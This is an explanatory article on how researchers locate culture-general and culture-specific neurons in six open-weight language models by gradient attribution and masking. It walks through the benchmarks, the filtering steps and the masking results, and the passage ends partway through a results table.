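# Culture-general and culture-specific neurons in language models, and what masking them shows about related cultures

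## What is a neuron in a language model, and how is a model's cultural knowledge tested?

A large language model is a computer program that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To calculate those probabilities, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Some of these neurons seem to matter for questions about life in one particular country. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons that contributed more to answers about Mexico than to answers about the average country. They found between 373 and 3,580 in each model and set them to zero while the model answered questions about sixteen cultures. Answers about Mexico got worse by the largest amount, and answers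 about Spain had the second-largest decline on average across the six models.

Yamamoto and colleagues call such a set culture-specific. They also found culture-general neurons, which contribute to answers to cultural questions pooled across all the countries. Mexico and Spain share a language and three centuries of colonial history, so a model might store some of its knowledge of the two in the same place. How far the results support this depends largely on what the researchers switched off and what the questions measure.

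### Layers, neurons and masking

All six models are transformers, the standard design for language models since 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) and sends it up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector:

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the token's vector after layer $l$. The attention module produces $a^{(l)}$, which adds information from other tokens, so the vector at the end of a question about snacks in Mexico can contain information about Mexico. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, called the "feed-forward layer" in older papers, produces $f^{(l)}$ by processing each token's vector separately.

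MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and much of the current thinking about what they do goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In its simple form, and leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors that training has fixed, and $f$ is a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the input resembles the "key" $k_i$, and it then determines how much of the "value" $v_i$ goes into the output. In the illustration that Geva and colleagues give, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the matching value puts most of its weight on "while" as the next word.

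They tested the idea on a 16-layer model by sampling 160 keys and having graduate students look for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often just a shared last word, while in the higher layers it was more likely to be a topic, such as television shows.

The comparison to a memory is only approximate, though. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token matched the actual next token of its key's top text only about 3.5 percent of the time, which is far above chance but still rare. In the lower ten layers, the two almost never matched. A typical input also activated hundreds of key-value pairs per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. Knowledge of a custom or a festival is therefore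 unlikely to be stored in a single neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer, which seems about right.

Newer models use a gated version of the MLP layer, which Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, set out for the Llama and Mistral families. It has two sets of keys, the gate projection and the up projection, and one set of values, the down projection. Unit $k$ of the layer contributes

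$$\sigma(g_k)\, u_k\, d_k$$

to the output, where $g_k$ and $u_k$ are the products of the input with the unit's gate key and up key, $d_k$ is its value vector, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function with $\sigma(0)=0$. Yamamoto and colleagues take the gate number $g_k$ as the neuron. If $g_k$ is zero the whole contribution vanishes, whatever $u_k$ happens to be. Chen and colleagues worked with $u_k$ instead, because in their trials it led to better neurons. Both numbers feed the same value vector, so the choice is partly a convention, but two studies of "MLP neurons" may not be counting the same thing.

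Yamamoto and colleagues also count neurons in the attention modules. These are the entries of the query, key and value vectors, which determine what information each token receives from the others. The model they used for most of their detailed analyses, gemma-3-12b-it, has 15,360 gate neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 737,280 in all. The attention modules add 393,216, for a total of 1,130,496. A neuron in this sense is a position in the network whose value changes with every token, while the weights that produce the value stay fixed after training.

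| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | MLP gate neurons | Attention neurons | Total, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | Google | 12 | 737,280 | 393,216 | 1.13 million |
| gemma-3-27b-it | Google | 27 | 1,333,248 | 507,904 | 1.84 million |
| Qwen3-14B | Alibaba | 14 | 696,320 | 286,720 | 0.98 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 8 | 458,752 | 196,608 | 0.66 million |
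| phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 | 716,800 | 307,200 | 1.02 million |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 10 | 921,600 | 204,800 | 1.13 million |

All six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The work requires this because researchers have to read and overwrite numbers during the computation. The models came out in 2024 and 2025 and are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

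Masking, or ablation, means holding chosen neurons at zero while the model runs. The weights stay as they were, so the researcher can lift the mask afterwards and try a different set. For a single neuron $n$ with normal value $\bar{u}$, the quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{correct answer} \mid n = \bar{u}) - P(\text{correct answer} \mid n = 0)$$

Measuring this directly for a million neurons would take a separate run for each one on every question, so the search for culture neurons relies on an estimate and uses masking only to check the sets it finds. Masking any large set of neurons might do some damage, so for the culture-general neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues also masked equally many randomly chosen neurons, in ten different draws, and compared the losses. Even a clear result shows only that the answers depended on those neurons, not that the knowledge is stored in them.

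### From facts to languages to cultures

The search for the neurons behind a particular piece of knowledge started with single facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, an early Google transformer with about 37,000 MLP neurons, sentences to complete, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They raised each neuron from zero to its normal value in twenty steps, measured how steeply the probability of the right answer was changing at each step, and added up the results to score the neuron. They then kept only the neurons that scored high across many wordings of the same fact, reasoning that a neuron that reacts to the phrasing should not do so consistently.

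About four neurons per fact remained. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. When Dai and colleagues instead chose neurons only for being highly active, zeroing them lowered the probability by only about 1.5 percent. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and facts of different types shared almost none.

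Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, studied neurons tied to whole languages rather than to facts. They ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through two open-weight models, LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, and identified the neurons that were active mostly for one or two of the languages. Zeroing one language's neurons mainly impaired the model's ability in that language. The largest LLaMA-2, for example, answered a question about climbing Mount Everest in a jumble of Traditional Chinese characters and English when its Simplified Chinese neurons were zeroed.

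Masking one language's neurons also hurt performance in related languages, much as a similar effect later appeared between Mexico and Spain. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, and masking either set hurt performance in the other language. Masking the French neurons hurt Spanish more than the remaining languages. Tang and colleagues thought the overlap between Chinese and Japanese probably came from the characters their scripts share, which is an explanation based on writing rather than on how people live.

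Chen and colleagues then extended the search for knowledge to Llama-2 and Mistral, using a method that the work on culture would later use too. They turned each question into multiple choice, so that the model has to produce only a letter, and used the probability of that letter as a proxy for knowledge of a long answer. But this method also gave high scores to some neurons related to the option letters themselves, or to words like "and" and "the", which they had to filter out.

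A model can handle a language well and still know little about some of the people who speak it. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 short questions in Korean about everyday life in South Korea and in North Korea. It scored about 32 percentage points lower on North Korea, and many of its wrong answers about the North described life in the South. Finding neurons for languages therefore left open whether a model also has separate neurons for cultures, which Yamamoto and colleagues investigated.

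### What counts as a culture

Yamamoto and colleagues treat each of the sixteen places in BLEnD, a collection of questions that Myung and colleagues built, as a culture. Thirteen are countries: Algeria, Azerbaijan, China, Ethiopia, Greece, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, North Korea, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three are regions: Assam in India, West Java in Indonesia, and Northern Nigeria, which Yamamoto and colleagues list as "Nigeria" in their tables. Because West Java is a province of Indonesia, part of the relation between these two "related cultures" is that one contains the other. The culture-specific neurons come from eight of the countries (China, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States), because these also appear in two of the other tests.

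Researchers can hardly avoid using a proxy for culture. In a survey of work on the cultural abilities of language technology, *CultureMINE* (2026) finds that 72.8 percent of papers use language as the main proxy, 22.2 percent use a country or region, and 5 percent use something else. Neither common proxy is very good. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) points out that many cultures can share a language and one culture can include several languages. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) objects to using countries as the unit because national groups hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country, and it cites BLEnD as one example.

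In BLEnD, five people from each place normally answered every question, and the most popular answer got 3.16 of the five votes on average. Some of the five came from the same town or district. A "Mexican" answer is therefore often one that three of the five people gave, and a Mexico-specific neuron is one that helps a model give such answers.

### The tests

BLEnD covers food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. People from each place wrote questions, and Myung and colleagues dropped those that could apply to only one country, which left 500 templates that can be used for any country. One item reads "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?" and offers cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. The right option is the most popular answer among British respondents, and the wrong ones are answers from people elsewhere. A wrong option can therefore be the right answer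 for another country, so the test largely measures whether a model can tell countries apart.

Myung and colleagues also measured how many words answers from different places shared. The most similar pairs were Indonesia and West Java, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. These answers came from people, so the similarity between Mexican and Spanish answers doesn't depend on any model. Yamamoto and colleagues kept the questions on education, family and holidays for testing and used the rest to find the neurons.

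For *CulturalBench* (2024), Chiu, Jiang and colleagues collected questions about 45 countries and regions from people who had lived there, and kept those on which at least four of five local annotators agreed. One question is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Humans get 92.4 percent right. Yamamoto and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, which has about 1,230 questions. Chiu and colleagues scored 40 percent on this version without looking at the questions, by always choosing the option whose wording a standard text-comparison model rated closest to the country's name. A model that no longer knew a country's customs but still associated chopsticks with China could therefore do better than guessing.

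*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of etiquette with 2,633 very short stories set in 75 countries. The model must judge whether the behavior in each story is acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neutral". In one story set in Egypt, Michael has dinner at a friend's house and empties his plate to show how much he liked the food. The correct answer is "no", because leaving a little food signals abundance and appreciation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the stories from entries in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, so they reflect that resource's account of each country's manners.

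The fourth cultural test concerns values. In *WorldValuesBench*, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) adapted the World Values Survey, which asked more than 94,000 people in 64 countries and territories the same questions between 2017 and 2022. One question asks how important leisure time is in your life, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Zhao and colleagues compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of human answers. Yamamoto and colleagues simplified this comparison. They told the model it was a person from a given country and scored its single answer by its distance from that country's most common answer, as a share of the largest possible distance. If the most common answer is 1 and the model answers 2, it scores 67 out of 100. This scoring ignores disagreement within the country.

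These four tests cover a wider range than most. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing only one narrow area, such as trivia or value questionnaires. These tests include at least both of those and etiquette. However, the main runs were all in English.

If masking also ruined a model's reading or its common sense, a fall on the cultural tests would mean little. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore added comparison tasks, which should not need cultural knowledge. CommonsenseQA asks everyday questions with five options. In QNLI the model sees a question and a sentence and says whether the sentence contains the answer; one of the questions is "What is the first major city in the stream of the Rhine?" MRPC shows two sentences and asks whether they mean the same. (An invented pair: "The firm cut 200 jobs on Monday"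 and "On Monday the company laid off 200 people".)

Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is imperfect. One CommonsenseQA question is about the island country where ferrets are popular, with Great Britain as the expected answer, and knowing about the Rhine helps with the QNLI item. A small loss on these tasks could therefore come from lost cultural knowledge as well as from general damage.

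| Test | Subject | Score from guessing | gemma-3-12b-it with nothing masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD (test categories) | everyday life | 25.0 | 64.2 |
| CulturalBench | customs and general cultural knowledge | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| NormAd | etiquette | 33.3 | 58.5 |
| WorldValuesBench | survey values | 49.9 | 64.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | common sense | 20.0 | 79.7 |
| QNLI | does the sentence answer the question? | 50.0 | 75.4 |
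| MRPC | paraphrase | 50.0 | 78.0 |

This model scores 53 points above guessing on CulturalBench but only 14 points above it on WorldValuesBench, because that test gives partial credit. A six-point loss would therefore remove about 11% of the model's margin over guessing on CulturalBench and about 43% on WorldValuesBench.

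## What makes a neuron culture-general or culture-specific, and how are the two kinds found?

Yamamoto and colleagues define both kinds of neuron by the procedure that finds them, CULNIG (culture neuron identification pipeline with gradient-based scoring). CULNIG scores every neuron by how much it helps the model answer BLEnD questions on food, sport and working life, makes two corrections for things that have little to do with culture, and keeps the neurons with the highest scores. A neuron is culture-general if it ranks near the top on the questions about all sixteen places together. It is Mexico-specific, for example, if it ranks near the top on the Mexican questions alone and also scores higher on them than for the average place by at least a fairly small margin. A neuron can meet both definitions.

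### A score for one neuron

Zeroing the neurons of gemma-3-12b-it one at a time on all 12,701 questions would take more than 14 billion runs of the model. CULNIG needs only one run per question, followed by a backward pass, a calculation that works back from the answer through the layers and yields the gradient for every neuron at once. The gradient is the rate at which the probability changes when the neuron's value changes very slightly. The attribution score multiplies the neuron's value by its gradient:

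$$s = n \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's value at one token, $x$ is the question and $y$ is the correct answer. Scoring all of a model's neurons on all the questions took up to four hours on one high-end graphics processor, or two processors for the largest model.

The formula comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent. Let $P(u)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $u$, and let $\bar{u}$ be its normal value. Close to $\bar{u}$,

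$$P(u) \approx P(\bar{u}) + P'(\bar{u})\,(u - \bar{u})$$

Setting $u = 0$ and rearranging gives

$$\bar{u}\,P'(\bar{u}) \approx P(\bar{u}) - P(0)$$

The left side is the attribution score, and the right side is the loss of probability from zeroing the neuron. For example, if a hypothetical neuron has a normal value of 2, and the probability of the right answer rises by 0.05 for each unit of that value, the score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. If the model normally gives the right answer a probability of 0.70, zeroing the neuron would lower it to an estimated 0.60.

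A neuron with the value −2 and a gradient of −0.05 gets the same score of 0.10. The scores should match because moving this neuron up to zero would also lower the probability. Methods that count how often a neuron is active, such as the one Tang and colleagues used for languages, treat negative values as inactivity, which is one reason Yamamoto and colleagues give for preferring gradients.

### How good is the estimate?

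The tangent gives a good estimate only if the curve is nearly straight between the neuron's normal value and zero. Dai and colleagues measured the slope at twenty points along that range. CULNIG measures it only at the neuron's normal value, which takes far less computation but is less reliable.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how far such estimates are from the real effects. In models of up to 9 billion parameters, they replaced the value of one component at a time with its value on a slightly altered text, and compared the resulting effect with the gradient estimate. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the whole range of effects, depending on the model and the task. The four largest errors all came from fact-recall tasks, which are probably the closest of their tasks to BLEnD. In Llama-3.1-8B,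 the base version of one of the six models here, the error was 53 percent on facts and about 20 percent on the two other tasks. These figures are for attention heads, which each consist of many neurons, so they do not apply directly to single neurons.

Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. The shape of the neuron's own activation function contributed almost nothing, and a correction based on that shape made the estimates much worse. Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one more backward pass, removed 56 to 67 percent of the error for MLP neurons measured before the activation function, as gate neurons are. CULNIG doesn't include this correction.

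However, CULNIG only has to put the neurons in roughly the right order, and these errors distort the order less than they distort the estimated effect sizes. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang found rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.72 between estimated and real effects, where 1 would mean exactly the right order. They regard this as a good overall ranking, but individual components can still be ranked far from their correct position. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest real effect but ranked 27th in the estimates.

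Some important components can get a score near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways in which this happens:

- Saturation affects mainly the queries and keys of the attention modules. A token may already give another token nearly all of its attention, so that a small change in the query makes no difference although a large change would. The gradient is then almost zero.
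- Cancellation happens when a component raises the probability directly and lowers it by way of later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel in the estimate, a small error in one of them can hide a real effect that is many times larger.

Queries and keys make up three-quarters of the attention neurons in gemma-3-12b-it, so CULNIG may well underrate the attention modules. Even so, the highest-scoring culture-general neuron in that model is a query neuron in layer 15.

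Kramár and colleagues found that the gradient estimate, despite its faults, did better than every other fast method they compared it with. They recommend using it as a first pass, followed by direct intervention on each promising component. Yamamoto and colleagues instead check their neurons by masking the whole set at once, which can show that the set matters but not whether every neuron in it contributes.

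### From one token to thousands of questions

A neuron has a different value at every token of a question, and therefore a different score. CULNIG takes the highest score:

$$s(x, y) = \max_i\, s_i(x, y)$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens. Yamamoto and colleagues reason that only some of the tokens in a question have cultural content, so an average would bury the few that matter. They tested this in gemma-3-12b-it by averaging over the tokens instead. They also tried a third score, which multiplies the weights that feed a neuron by the gradients of those weights. Neither alternative worked well. Masking about 8,000 neurons chosen by their average scores lowered accuracy on BLEnD by less than 5 points, while masking about as many chosen by their highest scores lowered it by 26.

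| Neurons masked in gemma-3-12b-it | Number | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 64.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.4 |
| CULNIG as published | 8,087 | 37.9 | 62.0 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| average over tokens instead of maximum | 8,151 | 59.5 | 75.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| weights times their gradients | 8,151 | 56.5 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| without the control that removes the question | 6,494 | 39.7 | 61.6 | 70.1 | 67.5 |

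This result is a little odd, because in theory the average should predict the effect of masking better than the maximum does. Masking holds a neuron at zero for every token of the text, so the first-order estimate of its effect is the sum of the scores over all the tokens, which is the average times the number of tokens. Perhaps the errors of the estimate add up over dozens of tokens, or perhaps Yamamoto and colleagues are right that tokens without cultural content make the average less informative. Either way, the Taylor expansion justifies only the score for a single token. The reason to take the maximum is that it finds neurons whose masking has a large effect.

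To get from single questions to a dataset $D$, CULNIG adds up the scores and weights each by the probability the model gave to the correct answer:

$$s(D) = \sum_q P(y_q \mid x_q)\; s(x_q, y_q)$$

The method weights each question in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the right answer, on the assumption that a question is more reliable evidence of the model's knowledge when the model is confident of that answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1, the question gets a ninth of the weight it would get at 0.9.

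The gradient works against this idea when the model is very sure, however. The model converts its final scores for the possible tokens into probabilities with a softmax function, and as a result every gradient of $P$ contains the factor $P(1-P)$. For an answer that consists of one letter, the influence of a question is therefore proportional to

$$P \times P(1-P) = P^2(1-P)$$

which is largest at a probability of two-thirds and then falls to zero. Other things being equal, a question that the model answers with 99 percent confidence counts about a fifteenth as much as one at 67 percent. The customs that a model knows best may thus have little influence on which neurons CULNIG picks.

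### Removing the question

A neuron can help a model answer a BLEnD question for reasons unrelated to culture. For instance, it may help the model follow the instruction to answer with a letter, or recognize that the options are foods. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their multiple-choice questions.

The first control in CULNIG is meant to lower the scores of neurons that only help with the question format. The control version of each item keeps the instruction and the four options but leaves out the question. Yamamoto and colleagues score each neuron the same way on the control versions and subtract that from its score on the full questions. A neuron that only helps with the format should score on both versions, so the subtraction should remove much of its score.

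A format neuron keeps part of its score after the control is subtracted, because the control scores are also weighted by the probability the model gives the right option. Suppose a format neuron scores 0.10 before weighting, both with and without the question. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.80 with the question and 0.25 without it, the neuron's weighted score falls from 0.08 to $0.80 \times 0.10 - 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.055$, about two-thirds of the original.

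Even so, the subtraction helps. When Yamamoto and colleagues left it out, masking the resulting neurons lowered scores on the cultural tests about as much as before, but the score on CommonsenseQA fell to 70.1 instead of 75.1, and the score on QNLI to 67.5 instead of 72.8. This set was also smaller, because the second control discarded more of the top-ranked neurons.

### Removing neurons for country names

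The second control is needed because every BLEnD question names a country. A neuron that only responds to the word "Mexico" and passes it on would help with the Mexican questions even though it contains nothing about life in Mexico, because the model cannot answer them without registering which country they are about.

Yamamoto and colleagues therefore made a small reading test called CountryRC, in which the correct answer is always a country named in the passage and knowledge of that country doesn't help. In one item, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, gets a reply from a company in only one of them and works there over the summer. The model must pick the country he went to from four options. ChatGPT wrote the fifty passages with a blank in place of the country, so the same passages can be used for every country. Thirty of them mention one country, and the other twenty add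 a second as a distraction.

CULNIG uses half of the passages to filter neurons and keeps the other half for testing. It ranks all neurons by their scores on the first half and removes those in the top 1 percent, regardless of their scores on BLEnD.

Yamamoto and colleagues tested the filter by masking the neurons found with and without it and testing the models on the other half of CountryRC. The next table shows the results and the approximate number of neurons the filter discarded, calculated from the thresholds and the published counts.

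| Model | Top-ranked neurons | Discarded by the filter | CountryRC accuracy, with the filter | CountryRC accuracy, without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 8,159 | 72 | 100 | 99.8 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 14,348 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,537 | 197 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,981 | 713 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| phi-4 | 7,782 | 335 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 9,626 | 344 | 99.6 | 98.3 |

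The filter made hardly any difference in four of the models, but it was essential in Llama and phi-4. Those two models answer every question correctly when nothing is masked, and their accuracy fell to about zero when Yamamoto and colleagues masked the neurons found without the filter. In phi-4, masking some 335 additional neurons out of a million was enough to cause the drop.

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the filter removes neurons that respond to country names. But a model that had only lost track of the country could still get about 25 percent by guessing among the four options, so a score of zero looks more like a model that has stopped giving usable answers. This could happen because CULNIG applies no format control to the CountryRC scores, so neurons that the model needs for any multiple-choice answer can also rank high there. The filter clearly catches neurons the models need,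 but these may include both neurons that respond to country names and neurons used to answer multiple-choice questions in general.

The filter can also discard neurons that it should keep. Zou, Jiao and Hu argue in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that single neurons often mix cultural knowledge with a response to particular words. If a neuron both responds to the word "Iran" and contributes knowledge about Iranian food, CULNIG has to keep or discard the whole neuron.

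### The cutoff for culture-general neurons

After the subtraction, CULNIG takes the top 1 percent of MLP neurons and the top 0.2 percent of attention neurons, then applies the CountryRC filter. The remaining neurons form the culture-general set, which has 8,087 neurons in gemma-3-12b-it and between 4,268 and 14,273 in the other models.

Yamamoto and colleagues chose these percentages by masking more and more of the top-ranked neurons in gemma-3-12b-it and tracking its test scores. The scores they later report for that model are therefore not quite independent of the choice. The other five models are a fairer check because the researchers applied the same percentages to them without further tuning.

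They also raised the cutoffs. Taking 2 percent of the MLP neurons nearly doubled the set to 15,426, but masking this larger set lowered the BLEnD score by only another 1.5 points. Scores fell by another 4.5 points on CulturalBench, 3.1 on CommonsenseQA and 4.1 on QNLI, so the additional neurons seem to matter about as much for general abilities as for culture. Tripling the share of attention neurons changed very little.

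The cutoffs guarantee that culture-general neurons make up less than 1 percent of all neurons, a figure Yamamoto and colleagues stress. The cutoffs also partly explain why most neurons in the set are MLP neurons, since they alone ensure that about 90 percent of the candidates in gemma-3-12b-it come from MLP layers. The real finding is how soon the effect on BLEnD levels off after the first percent.

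Which neurons are selected depends a good deal on the questions used. When Yamamoto and colleagues replaced the BLEnD questions with half of the etiquette stories in NormAd, they found 7,989 neurons, almost the same number as before. The two sets shared 1,347 neurons, which is far more than the 75 or so expected from two random sets with the same make-up, but only a sixth of either set.

A neuron can also count as culture-general without helping with many cultures. Because CULNIG adds up scores over questions, a neuron's pooled score is the sum of its scores for the sixteen places. A hypothetical neuron that scores 2 for every place has a pooled score of 32, and so does one that scores 32 for Mexico and 0 for the other fifteen. CULNIG treats them the same at this stage. Yamamoto and colleagues describe culture-general neurons as contributing "regardless of cultures", which may be true of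 most of them, but the selection only guarantees a high total.

### The cutoff for culture-specific neurons

To find the neurons for one country, CULNIG repeats the procedure with only that country's questions and takes the top 0.3 percent. Yamamoto and colleagues set this cutoff lower because they expected fewer culture-specific neurons than culture-general ones. In gemma-3-12b-it, it yields about 3,390 candidates per country. CULNIG then applies the CountryRC filter as before, followed by a further step that it does not use for culture-general neurons.

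Many of the candidates for Mexico would be candidates for most other countries too, simply because they help with cultural questions in general. To weed these out, CULNIG compares a neuron's score for the country, $s_c$, with its scores for all sixteen places:

$$z_c = \frac{s_c - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's average score over the sixteen places and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around that average. CULNIG drops the neuron if $z_c$ is below 0.5. So a Mexico-specific neuron has to score at least half a standard deviation above its own average on the Mexican questions. Yamamoto and colleagues settled on 0.5 in a preliminary experiment, whose results they do not give. (CAPE, the rival method, works on a different principle and looks for neurons whose activity is confined to texts from few cultures.)

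Two invented neurons show what the rule allows. The first scores 10 for Mexico, 8 for Spain and 1 for each of the other fourteen places. Its average is

$$\mu = \frac{10 + 8 + 14 \times 1}{16} = 2$$

and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{8^2 + 6^2 + 14 \times 1^2}{16}} = \sqrt{7.125} \approx 2.67$$

This gives z-scores of $8/2.67 \approx 3.0$ for Mexico and $6/2.67 \approx 2.25$ for Spain, both far above 0.5. If the neuron also ranks in the top 0.3 percent for both countries and passes the CountryRC filter, it counts as both Mexico-specific and Spain-specific.

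The second invented neuron scores 5.0 for eight of the places and 4.8 for the other eight, so its average is 4.9 and its standard deviation is 0.1. Its z-score is 1 for each of the first eight places, and it can count as specific to all of them even though it contributes almost as much to the rest. This is possible because the rule measures a difference only against the neuron's own spread, which is very small here.

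Such small differences could come from the test rather than from the model. A country's score is a sum over its questions, and the formulas don't correct for the number of questions. If one country had 4 percent more questions than the others, a hypothetical neuron that helped equally with every question would score 5.0 for that country and 4.8 for the others. The scores are also weighted by probability, so a country can score higher if the model tends to assign higher probability to the right answers about it.

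A single neuron can be specific to at most twelve of the sixteen countries, because at most $1/(1 + 0.5^2)$, or 80 percent, of any group of numbers can be half a standard deviation or more above the group's average. To ensure that no neuron is specific to more than one country, the threshold would have to be above $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ standard deviations instead of 0.5. At that level, the invented Mexico and Spain neuron would be specific to Mexico alone.

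"Specific" here means "above average", not "exclusive". This definition is defensible because a neuron for the Spanish language or for Catholic holidays would be useful for several countries, and a strict threshold would miss it for some of them. But it also allows two countries to share some "specific" neurons, which affects what masking can show about related cultures.

### How many neurons pass

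The number of neurons that pass varies widely between models and countries.

| Model | Candidates per country, about | Fewest specific neurons | Most specific neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 3,390 | 2,101 (South Korea) | 3,041 (United States) |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 5,520 | 3,580 (Mexico) | 5,061 (South Korea) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,950 | 1,473 (Iran) | 2,204 (South Korea) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,970 | 345 (United Kingdom) | 782 (Indonesia) |
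| phi-4 | 3,070 | 1,039 (Spain) | 1,524 (South Korea) |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 3,380 | 1,665 (United Kingdom) | 2,603 (South Korea) |

In gemma-3-12b-it, between 62 and 90 percent of a country's candidates, the highest-scoring neurons, pass both filters and count as culture-specific. The filters are hardly selective for the United States, where nine out of ten candidates pass. In Llama, the filters remove most of the candidates for every country.

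South Korea has the most specific neurons in four of the six models. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have more neurons dedicated to South Korean culture, but the counts are weak evidence for that. South Korea has the fewest in gemma-3-12b-it. Every country also starts with the same number of candidates, so the differences come entirely from the two filters. The number of questions and the model's confidence may affect how many candidates pass them.

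### Can one neuron be both?

CULNIG doesn't remove either kind of neuron before searching for the other, so the same neuron can end up in both sets. A high score for one country raises a neuron's pooled score, so a neuron that is among the best for Mexico is more likely to rank high in the general search. The nearly uniform neuron with scores of 5.0 and 4.8 would be an even stronger candidate for both sets. Its total of 78.4 is more than twice that of the Mexico and Spain neuron, and it still passes the z-score test for eight places.

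Yamamoto and colleagues do not report how many neurons are both culture-general and culture-specific, or how many are specific to more than one country. The overlap could be large. If the invented Mexico and Spain neuron ranked high enough overall, it would belong to the Mexican, Spanish and culture-general sets, and masking any one of them would switch it off.

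## What does a model lose when its culture-general neurons are masked?

When Yamamoto and colleagues masked the culture-general neurons in six models, each model's accuracy on BLEnD fell by between 21 and 30 percentage points. Qwen3-14B's fell the most, from 65.96 percent to 35.84 percent. Masking the same number of random neurons lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2.4 points. The culture-general neurons make up less than 1 percent of the neurons in each model, but with them masked, the models kept only 20 to 41 percent of their margin over the 25 percent expected from guessing.

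Each cell of the table gives the score with nothing masked, then with the culture-general neurons masked, then with random neurons masked (the average of ten draws). An asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 64.2 / 37.9* / 63.6 | 78.1 / 62.0* / 77.3 | 58.5 / 52.0* / 57.6 | 64.1 / 58.5* / 64.0 | 79.7 / 75.1* / 79.2 | 75.4 / 72.8 / 75.5 | 78.0 / 78.7 / 78.2 |
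| gemma-3-27b-it | 61.4 / 40.0* / 62.2 | 81.3 / 69.8 / 78.3 | 58.8 / 52.3* / 57.2 | 64.5 / 61.0 / 62.1 | 80.9 / 79.3 / 78.4 | 91.4 / 90.8 / 87.6 | 78.3 / 78.9 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 / 35.8* / 65.5 | 76.9 / 57.1* / 76.0 | 56.9 / 49.0* / 56.3 | 65.2 / 60.7* / 64.5 | 81.8 / 75.2* / 80.9 | 71.3 / 76.2 / 71.5 | 79.9 / 78.7* / 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.2 / 32.2* / 57.8 | 70.5 / 36.9* / 67.3 | 47.7 / 37.7* / 43.9 | 64.1 / 51.7* / 61.6 | 76.7 / 52.0* / 72.8 | 64.4 / 48.6 / 55.8 | 73.9 / 69.4 / 70.5 |
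| phi-4 | 63.9 / 35.1* / 63.3 | 78.3 / 57.7* / 76.9 | 59.7 / 51.8 / 56.4 | 65.0 / 66.5 / 61.8 | 80.4 / 70.6* / 78.9 | 89.2 / 85.8 / 87.0 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 76.0 |
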